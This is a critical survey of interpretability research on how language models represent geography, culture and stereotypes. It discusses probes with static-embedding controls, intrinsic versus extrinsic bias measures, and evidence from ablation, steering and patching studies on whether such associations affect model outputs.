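Some of these words could be read as stereotypes. In a smaller test with 86 cities, "coconut", "crocodile" and "plantations" were closer to the warmer cities, while "physicist", "violinist" and "sculptor" were closer to the colder ones. A colonial view of the world, in which the tropics have nature and Europe has culture, may well have influenced the text. The associations could also arise because coconuts grow in warm places and a great deal of English-language writing is about European scientists and musicians. A probe for temperature can use all these words whatever the reason for the associations.

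The same applies to clusters of place and landscape words. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) point out in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the Wikipedia articles on Loughborough and Market Harborough both mention "market town" and "Leicester" in their opening paragraphs. A model could represent the two towns similarly for that reason alone. The words "Inverness", "glen" and "heather" in the invented cluster could be close for a similar reason.

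De Sabbata and colleagues found that some features in Mistral-7B were active on places near one another. But each prompt gave the country, province or state after the place name, so prompts for neighbouring places often had a word in common.

### What the language model adds

Llama-2's advantage over static vectors remained when Barenholtz resampled whole countries to check that a few of them weren't responsible. Most of the advantage arises after layer 0. At that layer, before any processing in context, the activations predicted coordinates about as well as GloVe and word2vec. Averaging the model's starting vectors over all the tokens in a name gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so the later layers do more than combine the pieces of a name.

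Barenholtz's study shows that a probe's accuracy on held-out names is not enough to establish a world model, but Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack one. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage, because each is already tied to a specific place, while a language model has to infer which Paris a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the test data. The largest language model tested has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better on the harder tests.

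Some newer models clearly contain a lot of information about locations within a country. For *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked 29 models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France. The best answers, from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, were off by 87 km on average. France is roughly 1,000 km across, so these answers reflected far more than which country the towns are in. The researchers also trained probes on 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900, and the predictions tended to improve with model size. They didn't test static embeddings on the same towns, so we don't know how much of this local information simple co-occurrence could supply.

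*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares how different systems arrange the same concepts relative to one another, with word2vec and GloVe as controls. The language models' arrangements were significantly more similar to each other than to those of either set of static vectors, and the paper concludes that surface co-occurrence can't explain the similarity. This is good evidence that language models share something that static vectors lack, but what they share could still be a more detailed record of patterns in similar training text.

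The best evidence that a model uses what a probe finds concerns time rather than place. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one "time neuron" in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model predicted different decades for a famous song, film and book. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, added a vector for a chosen year to the same model's activations, which made the model more likely to give a release date close to that year.

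Many of the spatial features in Modell's study picked out individual US states, which fits the idea that the map is largely a set of regions. Modell did not try to steer the model's representation of location, but Gurnee and Tegmark switched off two "space neurons". For one of them, the ten passages in which the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate, with phrases such as "tropical monsoon". That neuron's activity varies with location, but it might be more accurate to call it a climate neuron.

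### Control tasks

An older safeguard addresses a different problem, in which a probe memorises the answers instead of finding them in the representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories. "Walk" might always count as an adjective, for example. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

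selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could have got nearly the same score on the real task just by memorising words.

Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the scores are hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random labels is a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probe received activations from a random model, so the score depends on the representations as well as on the probe.

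A control task would be of very little use for place names. A probe can benefit from memorising random labels only if the same words appear in training and testing. These studies test the probe on new places, so memorising random coordinates for the training places would not help it. Linear probes on Llama-2 and GloVe would therefore both pass this check.

Controls that use random examples also can't show that a pattern goes beyond word co-occurrence. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) builds a timeline from text embeddings by subtracting the vectors of late texts from those of early ones. Its control uses texts chosen at random, regardless of date. This can show that the timeline isn't noise, but word co-occurrence could still explain it. A similar method works in GloVe, which is trained only on word co-occurrence.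 There, a city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" has a correlation of 0.61 with its latitude.

### What a stereotype study would need

Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations for several hundred first names, and it accurately predicts how survey respondents rated people with each name for stinginess. By Barenholtz's standard, the researchers should also train the same probe on static vectors for those names, with the same training and test items, and report how much and in what way the activations do better.

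If the static vectors do as well as the activations, the researchers may still have found a stereotype, because a stereotype learned from text should also show up in word co-occurrence. But they could not claim that the model had learned anything beyond those word patterns, such as a general belief about Scots. Even if the activations did clearly better, the researchers would still not know whether the association affects what the model writes.

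The researchers should also compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the nationality each name suggests. In geography, this shortcut makes a map look better than it is, but in a stereotype study it could reproduce the stereotype itself, since a stereotype treats members of a group alike. A probe that did no better might only be recognising Scottish names and assigning them the survey's average rating. To check, the researchers could leave all Scottish names out of the probe's training data. If the probe still predicted that people with those names seem stingy, it couldn't have learned this from the survey ratings of Scottish names.

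Removing the word "Scottish" from the test material would not rule out word co-occurrence, because a story about a Scot may still mention kilts and lochs. Barenholtz tested stories whose writer had been told not to name the emotion they described. Averaged word vectors still identified the right one of 12 emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing, because the other words in the stories were enough to indicate it.

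The most informative test items would describe facts that contradict the usual associations. Barenholtz suggests using places whose described locations differ from what readers would expect from their names. For people, a researcher could pair a passage about a generous Fiona and a stingy Ingrid with a copy that exchanges the names. Both passages have the same average static vector, so any difference a probe finds between them must come from how the model combines the words.

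## Do measured associations predict what a model says or decides?

An association in a model's vectors matters to a loan applicant only if it changes the loan decision. Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it uses the model's representations, as WEAT does, and extrinsic if it uses a system's behavior, such as its answers or its errors about different groups. Much of the early research took intrinsic measurements and assumed that they predicted extrinsic ones.

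### Early tests with word vectors

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked this assumption on hundreds of trained systems. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then used them as fixed inputs to larger systems, which they trained for one of two tasks. The first was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a system that associates farmers with men may pick the nurse. The second was to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

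The extrinsic measures were gaps between groups in recall (the share of true cases the system finds) and precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). A system that finds 80% of hate speech against men and 70% of hate speech against women has a recall gap of 10 percentage points.

The researchers needed vectors with many different levels of bias, so they made some more biased and others less so. One method removed a small part of the training text, so that sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" became rarer or more common relative to "He was a talented housekeeper". The other method moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart. After each change, they measured WEAT and the gaps again.

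WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps in the pronoun task when the system used word2vec, but none when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers changed the vectors after training and negative when they changed the training text instead, so the combined data showed no correlation. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants had an overall positive correlation.

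Even with the unmodified vectors, the results were inconsistent. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. One reason may be that the researchers trained the rest of each system after fixing the vectors, which could teach the system to rely on the gender information in them or to ignore it.

Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with WEAT lists taken from the test material itself, so both measures cover the same words. The correlations for pronouns were then moderate to high, but those for hate speech were still weak or absent. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with extrinsic ones on the same dataset accounted for only 2.5% of their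 variation when the researchers computed it on a different dataset.

These results suggest that an intrinsic score can predict behaviour on the words it was computed from, but is little help in predicting behaviour on other words. However, *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) finds no consistent correlation between intrinsic scores and behaviour across 19 models that compute activations in context, even after correcting for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

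### Intrinsic measures that disagree with one another

A measure can't predict behaviour well if it doesn't agree with other measures of the same thing. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) compared several intrinsic measures on five models. Two of the measures put the same words into template sentences and apply the same WEAT formula. They differ only in whether they use the vector for the whole sentence or for the word inside it. Across eight bias tests, the correlation between the two measures was 0.84 for ELMo, an early context-sensitive model, but −0.44 for BERT.

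A programming error caused some of the confusion in earlier results. When May and colleagues tested sentence vectors in 2019, their code retrieved ELMo's character vectors instead of its word vectors. With the correct vectors, the effect size for the association of male and female names with career and family changed from −0.38 to 1.38.

Husse and Spitz didn't measure any behaviour, so their study is not direct evidence against a link between representations and outputs. But noise of this kind would hide such a link. A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the effect:

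observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each measure's variation that isn't measurement error. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 1 appears as about 0.55, and a true correlation of 0.4 appears as about 0.22. With only a handful of models or word lists, a correlation of 0.22 is impossible to tell from zero.

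### A bias score from concept vectors

The most favourable evidence for a link comes from newer measures that use activations instead of single words. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, built one called BiasLens. To measure whether a model associates doctors with one gender, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes sentences about doctors. At each layer, a simple classifier learns to tell the model's activations on these sentences from those on random web text. The classifier's weights give a direction for "doctor".
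2. The model processes a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person". At each layer, the program pushes the activation along the "doctor" direction until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. An SAE converts the last layer's activations, with and without the push, into features. The program rescales both sets to the same length and subtracts one from the other, which gives a concept vector.
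4. The program repeats these steps for "male" and "female" and calculates

score = |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|

If the two cosines are 0.50 and 0.42, the score is 0.08. The formula drops the sign, so the score would be the same if "doctor" were closer to "female" by the same amount.

Gao and colleagues compared these scores with six other measures on three open models. The table shows the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the items.

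| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in recall for positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to changed wording | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in overall predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| WEAT on sentences | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Probability of gendered sentences | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports "strong agreement", with correlations above 0.85. Only four of the twelve extrinsic correlations, shown in the first four rows, are that high, and two are clearly negative. Each of the twelve is calculated from only six items. Randomly ordering six items would produce a correlation of 0.89 or more once in 60 times, so four such results are unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of −0.94 is just as hard to explain that way. The paper's text also gives different values for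 two of the entries, 0.43 instead of 0.14 and 0.60 instead of 0.89.

The six items are topics in restaurant and film reviews, such as food and service, not social groups. The extrinsic measures compare how well the model judges the sentiment of reviews that mention a topic with how well it judges reviews that don't. Only the last two rows concern gender and occupations. Of those two, the probability measure is closer to what a model would write, and it has the weaker correlations.

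Gao and colleagues also used the score to look for biases that have no existing test. In Gemma 2 2B, "surgery" scored 0.11 for public versus private insurance, higher than for gender, wealth, race or being a native. They take this as a sign of biased clinical assumptions. But the score is a difference between cosines, so it doesn't show which kind of insurance is closer to surgery or whether the model would recommend different treatment.

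Other recent studies report a link. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) finds that a measure of change in a model's representations correlates with its behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks tested. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applies the same metrics to the pre-trained model and the prompted task, and finds that bias can carry over from the model to the task. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), studies that retrain a model for a task tend to find weak links, while some that only prompt it find stronger ones. This makes sense because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

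### When a model associates a name with status but doesn't use it

In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, Bai and colleagues had eight models assign words to names such as Ben and Julia. The models made stereotypical pairings even though they did well on explicit tests of bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for where a bias is found, and "implicit" and "explicit" for how openly a model expresses it. The mismatch Bai and colleagues found is between two kinds of output, neither of which shows what the activations contain.

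The most detailed recent study of whether associations predict decisions is *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026). It tested eight models with Chilean surnames. Ten were elite surnames, typical of wealthy families in Santiago, ten were common and ten were rare. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual.

In the forced association test, a model was given only a surname and had to divide 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status. In a second version, it could decline to guess. In the decision task, the models scored 192 invented profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name, but was otherwise identical.

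| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Guessed status from elite surnames when free to decline | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.021 |
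| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −0.034 |

The associations were large in several models. Rarity doesn't explain them, because elite surnames also received more points than rare ones in all eight models. Yet the decisions hardly changed, and for five models the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

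The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models, but with so few data points the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The sign also depends on the units, because the standardised effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. Nearly all the effects are close to zero, which leaves very little for an association to predict, so the small effects are much better evidence than the correlation.

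GPT-5.4 Mini's results fit the idea that training suppresses an association without removing it. The model never guessed a person's status when it could decline, but when it had to answer, its answers differed by 40.8 points. Suppression can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3.6 Flash readily guessed status and still didn't use it in its decisions.

A simpler reason is that the profiles gave the model enough information to decide without the surname. Each contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most of the prompts specified how to weigh them. Removing the weights made no difference that survived correction for multiple tests, but the profiles still contained the evidence. A name can more easily influence a choice between two people. Bai and colleagues used such comparisons in a second test and found stereotypical decisions.

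Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with surnames in a way that its associations could not have predicted. It gave the same profiles lower scores with any surname than without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Abdullah X did not run the planned repeats and robustness checks, so we don't know how stable these results are.

### When a name changes the answer

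Associations are much easier to see in answers to open-ended questions. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that began "My name is" and a first name, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing or traditions. They tested four open models with 900 names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini. Another language model judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular country's culture, and its judgements were right for 95% of a sample of 300. The researchers then took the rate at which answers leaned that way when the prompt included a name and subtracted the rate when it did not.

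In Llama 3.1 8B, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers that leaned towards the name's country by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. The average effect across countries and models was far smaller. The share rose from 7.1% to 12.1% for answers about clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for answers about traditions. Most names had little effect, and a few accounted for many of these answers.

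When users had Irish, Brazilian or Filipino names, some models gave fewer suggestions from the matching country than when no name was given. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models have only weak associations for these names. The Irish result is probably due in part to the list of names, which included James. Answers to users called James leaned towards the United States in 12.2% of cases and towards Ireland in 3.4%.

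The wording of the question also affected the answers. Questions containing the word "tradition" rarely produced answers tied to one country when the prompt had no name in it, but often did when it had one. An association can therefore have no visible effect until a prompt includes both a name and a question that makes the name relevant.

Most of these suggestions draw on cultural associations, like the link between Korea and kimchi. The prompts gave no other information about the users, such as where they grew up, so the study doesn't show whether the models would apply these associations to people they don't fit.

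### Stereotypes in open-ended stories

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for stereotypes that researchers had not chosen in advance. They gave 23 models one fact about a character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. The models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, and three other language models recorded what each story revealed about the character. The measure of association is called lift:

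lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

Here, a is the fact in the prompt and b is a detail the model added. If 4% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated how much these reinforce harmful stereotypes.

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial jobs, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them.

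Lift compares how often a detail appears in a model's stories about one group with how often it appears in its stories overall. It doesn't use population data, so a high lift doesn't show that the model exaggerates a real difference. A detail with a high lift can also be rare. For example, a model that gives a certain job to 1% of one group and 0.4% of all characters has a lift of 2.5. British raters may also have missed stereotypes that readers of Hindi or Ukrainian would recognise.

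Some of these models do almost perfectly on BBQ, a widely used test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. One version of Claude Opus scores 99.7%. Extrinsic measures can therefore conflict with one another as much as intrinsic ones do, and whether a representation predicts behaviour depends on which behaviour a researcher tests.

### What a mismatch implies about a representation

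When Le Jeune and colleagues added an instruction not to use stereotypes, the models produced fewer harmful associations. An instruction to write diverse and inclusive characters didn't have this effect. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so fewer stereotypes in the output are not evidence that the model has lost the association, and the stereotypes may return with a different prompt.

An association can also remain in the activations without lowering anyone's score, because the model may use it only as ordinary knowledge, for instance to answer a question about Chilean society.

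A model can also produce biased output when researchers find no matching association in its representations. This usually reflects a limitation of the measure, since the model computes its output from its activations. The researchers may have looked at the wrong layer or token, or the association may lie in a direction that their word lists don't capture.

A low correlation across models also does not show that the association has no effect within each one. Suppose three models have association strengths of 10, 20 and 40, and that 40%, 20% and 10% of the association, respectively, reaches the decision, perhaps because the third model's developers trained hardest against discrimination. The effect on the decision is 4 in all three. The strength of the association would then not help predict which model discriminates most, even though removing the association would end the discrimination in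 all three.

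## Which interventions show that a model uses an association?

To learn whether a model uses an association, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe how its output changes. They can remove a feature or direction (ablation), add or amplify one (steering), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). Each method can mislead in a different way, so a convincing study usually combines them.

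### Removing a feature

To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of an activation that lies along it. If a is the activation and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

a′ = a − (a·u)u

This leaves all components orthogonal to u unchanged. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers convert the activation into features, set one feature to zero, and convert the result back. The SAE loses some information in these conversions, so the right baseline is a run in which the activation also passes through the SAE, but with every feature left unchanged.

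If a model becomes less likely to set a story about Fiona in a glen after researchers remove a feature for Scottish names, this is evidence that the feature is necessary for at least part of the name's effect on the setting in those prompts.

If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may still use it, because networks can have backup pathways. For example, a model might write about glens whenever a feature for Scottish names or a feature for Celtic names is active. Its output would then change only if both features were removed.

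*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) may have run into this problem. It ablated the 100 top-ranked candidate features of each of several types, one at a time. No single ablation reduced the likelihood of stereotypical sentence completions by more than 2.38% (one table caption puts the maximum below 1%), and about half of the ablations increased it. The paper attributes this to highly redundant circuits, but we would also expect a roughly even split between increases and decreases if the features had nothing to do with stereotypes. Ablating the features in groups would help distinguish these explanations.

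Ablation can also produce an effect by damaging the model. A model that can no longer write a coherent story will mention fewer glens, even if the ablated feature had no link to them. Researchers therefore need to test unrelated abilities too. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did this after suppressing neurons they had linked to culture. Scores on tests of cultural knowledge fell by up to 30%, while scores on general tests of language understanding hardly changed. Neurons linked to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures, so a neuron linked to Scottish culture might also support knowledge of Irish culture.

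### Adding a feature

Steering adds a direction v to the activation:

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength. If adding a Scottish direction moves Ingrid's story to the Highlands, the direction is sufficient at that strength to produce that setting. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it reads the name "Fiona". A large enough α can also move the activations far outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it works on ordinary text.

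Researchers must also choose which feature to add or remove. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) distinguishes features that correlate with a demographic group in the input from features that strongly affect the predicted word. It predicts that removing the correlated features will have diffuse effects, on control tasks as well as on bias. A feature that is reliably active on Scottish names could therefore be a poor target for an intervention even if its label is accurate.

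### Copying activations, and a shortcut

Patching avoids some of these problems because the copied activation comes from a real input. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) creates the second input by changing a stereotypical profession, which keeps the activations realistic while reversing the expected prediction. It also describes a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who found that only a few attention heads in GPT-2 had a large effect on bias. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that do the attention step in parallel.)

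Testing every location this way takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (slope of the output score with respect to the activation) · (activation in run A − activation in run B)

Run B is the run that would receive the copied activation. The output score is usually a margin, such as the model's score for "Highlands" minus its score for "Norway". The method runs the model on both inputs, then does one backward pass through run B to compute the slopes.

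Suppose a feature's activation is 2 in the Fiona story and 0 in the Ingrid story. If the margin rises by 0.5 per unit of activation at the Ingrid value, attribution patching estimates that copying the Fiona activation into the Ingrid story would raise the margin by 0.5 × 2 = 1. This assumes that the slope is constant from 0 to 2. If a later layer responds only once the activation exceeds 1, the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero even though copying the activation would change the answer. Attribution patching is good for finding candidate features, but researchers should confirm the important ones by copying the activations and measuring the effect.

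### Switching countries in Gemma 2 2B

The most successful interventions on groups of co-active features concern facts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of SAE features that represent a country, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital city of China is", and then did the following:

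1. At each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on any token of the prompt.
2. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens.
3. They removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these are usually too general to interpret.
4. They treated each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

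Two features can have a correlation above 0.9 without representing the same thing. If both are active only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever each represents. The links therefore mainly show which features are active on the same words, and the case that a component represents China depends on the interventions.

Each prompt produced several components. The researchers ablated them one at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three components had a marked effect. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, it favored other capitals, led by Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Without the component for capital cities, the most likely next words were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none of them above 12%. These effects are quite specific, since the first ablation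 removed information about the country and the second removed information about the type of answer.

Deng and colleagues switched one country for another by removing the first country's component and amplifying the second's. They used prompts worded differently from those they had used to find the components. They counted a switch as successful if the model gave the right answer for the new country. They also switched relations, for example from capital to language, and ran the same tests on translations of English words and on changes to verbs, such as putting them in the past tense.

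| Task | New country or word | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, amplifying and removing only the most influential feature succeeded 83% of the time, less often than doing the same with the whole group of features. Results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with a 93% success rate for countries.

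The researchers tried 20 steering strengths and chose the one with the highest success rate, 96%. With ten countries and three facts about each, there are 270 possible switches, so choosing the best strength could have inflated that rate by only a few percentage points through luck. The success rate for a strength fixed in advance would still be more informative.

Removing the components for countries did little other damage. The model still correctly answered every question about other country facts and verbs, and 93% of those about translation. The components for verbs were much less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, including facts about countries.

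None of this concerns stereotypes. There is no correct answer to how generous a person called Fiona is, as there is to what a country's capital is. Deng and colleagues could almost never switch the model to giving a synonym or an antonym, which also have no single right answer. But they had no success with the past tense, which does have a definite answer, so the lack of one can't be the only difficulty.

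The automatic labels would not have been enough to find the components. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland. The researchers had to choose the components for each country and relation partly by hand, based on the effect of removing them.

### Stereotypes in three models

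*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) combined probes, attribution patching and ablation to study stereotypes directly. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, social class and sexual orientation.

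In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without further information, the right answer is that we can't tell. Llama chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, in Dutch Llama still chose the grandfather. That answer comes close to the definition of a stereotype, because the model applied a generalisation to someone the text had described as an exception.

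The researchers tested where this information is decodable by training a probe at each layer to distinguish two versions of the same questions, one with the correct answer added and one with the stereotypical answer. The text of each question contradicts the stereotype. The probes did best in the middle layers, with average scores of 0.85 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.90 for Gemma (chance is 0.5). Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

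In these questions, however, the stereotypical answer is always wrong, so a probe could succeed by detecting that an answer contradicts the text, without any information about stereotypes. Adding questions in which the text makes the stereotypical answer correct would control for this. Running the same probe on averaged static embeddings would also show how much it could learn from the answer words alone.

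Attribution patching's estimates of influence on the answer began to rise in the middle layers and peaked at the final layer in all three models. This peak came later than the probe's, by 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure decodability and influence separately, which seems right. But we can learn little about stereotypes from the size of the gap between the layers where the two peak. Everything that affects the answer has to pass through the final layer, so influence is likely to peak there for almost any question. The gap is then the distance from the probe's peak to the end of the network. Repeating the measurement with questions about capital cities, for example, would show whether the gap is different for stereotypes.

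The researchers next looked for SAE features whose activation differed between the stereotypical answer and the alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson". They kept the top three for each category, layer and part of the layer. Of the 1,741 features kept from one set of Llama SAEs, 139 had labels on Neuronpedia, and 123 of those labels matched the category the feature was selected for. Many of these features seem to represent the groups themselves, including families of features for pronouns, kinship, body weight and mental illness. Finding a feature for old age doesn't show that it also represents the belief that old people can't use phones.

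To measure what the features do, the researchers ablated them one at a time and tested the models on a separate set of stereotypes. They used four sets of SAEs, two of them for the same Llama model. In the table, a negative change means less measured bias.

| SAEs | Model | Share of features active on a token | Average change in bias | Features whose removal reduced bias | Significant reductions |
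|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 1% | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3 8B | 82% | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

The two Llama sets gave considerably different results, although the language model is the same. On stereotypes about disability, removing features increased bias by an average of 0.280 with Llama-Scope, reduced it by an average of 0.090 with Gemma-Scope, and had almost no average effect with the other two sets.

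The differences may be partly because the two multilingual sets are barely sparse, as the third column shows. In Qwen-Multi, about 27,000 of the 32,768 features are active on a typical token, so removing one of them is unlikely to change much. A small effect is therefore better evidence about the SAE than about whether Qwen uses stereotypes.

The last column doesn't correct for the thousands of tests behind it. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant reduction by chance, and only the figure for Llama-Scope is clearly higher than that. Even that result needs a control, because the study reports no ablations of randomly chosen features. The study subtracts a baseline from the bias after the ablation, but doesn't specify whether the baseline activations also passed through the SAE. If they didn't, part of every measured effect is the SAE's reconstruction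 error.

The study also tested whether each feature had similar effects across languages and social categories. Between 6% and 18% of the features did in all the languages tested, but none did across all social categories. So far, then, there is no sign of a general "stereotype feature" that developers could remove.

### Steering towards a culture

For cultural associations, the main evidence comes from steering. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of 22 countries, including Scotland. They ran 4,334 statements about the countries' cultures through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and selected the SAE features whose activity was most informative about the country. For each country, they took the average activity of these features, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the difference into a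 direction to add to the activations.

When a creative writing prompt named no country, 33.1% of Gemma 2 9B's answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom, as measured by the same features. The researchers tested steering against adding "I am from" and the country's name to the prompt. Two other language models judged which of two answers reflected the culture better and which contained rarer cultural details.

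With Gemma 2 9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Adding the direction to a prompt that already named the country worked better, beating the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

These figures probably overstate the method's advantage. For each country, the researchers picked the lowest steering strength at which the steered answers scored higher on culture than answers to the prompt that named the country, as long as the text stayed fluent. Unless they used separate prompts to pick the strength, they selected for the advantage they then measured.

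Steering still failed sometimes. For Egypt, it won 5 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 11, and for Israel it won 5 and lost 10. Steering helped for both countries when the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that these directions contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country well enough on their own.

The study is good evidence that adding the directions can bring out cultural details. It doesn't show that a model normally uses these directions when it reads a name or a place, because the researchers never removed any.

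Neighbouring countries also share features, as England, Scotland, Ireland and the United Kingdom do for British culture and politics. Subtracting the average of 21 other countries, most of them far from Britain, leaves much of this overlap in the Scottish direction. If that direction moves Ingrid's story to a misty valley with a stone cottage, the cause could be a general idea of the British Isles.

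### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Some of the best evidence that a model's decisions depend on a representation comes from hiring experiments. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender and asked whether to offer an interview. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate nearly eliminated the differences. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%.

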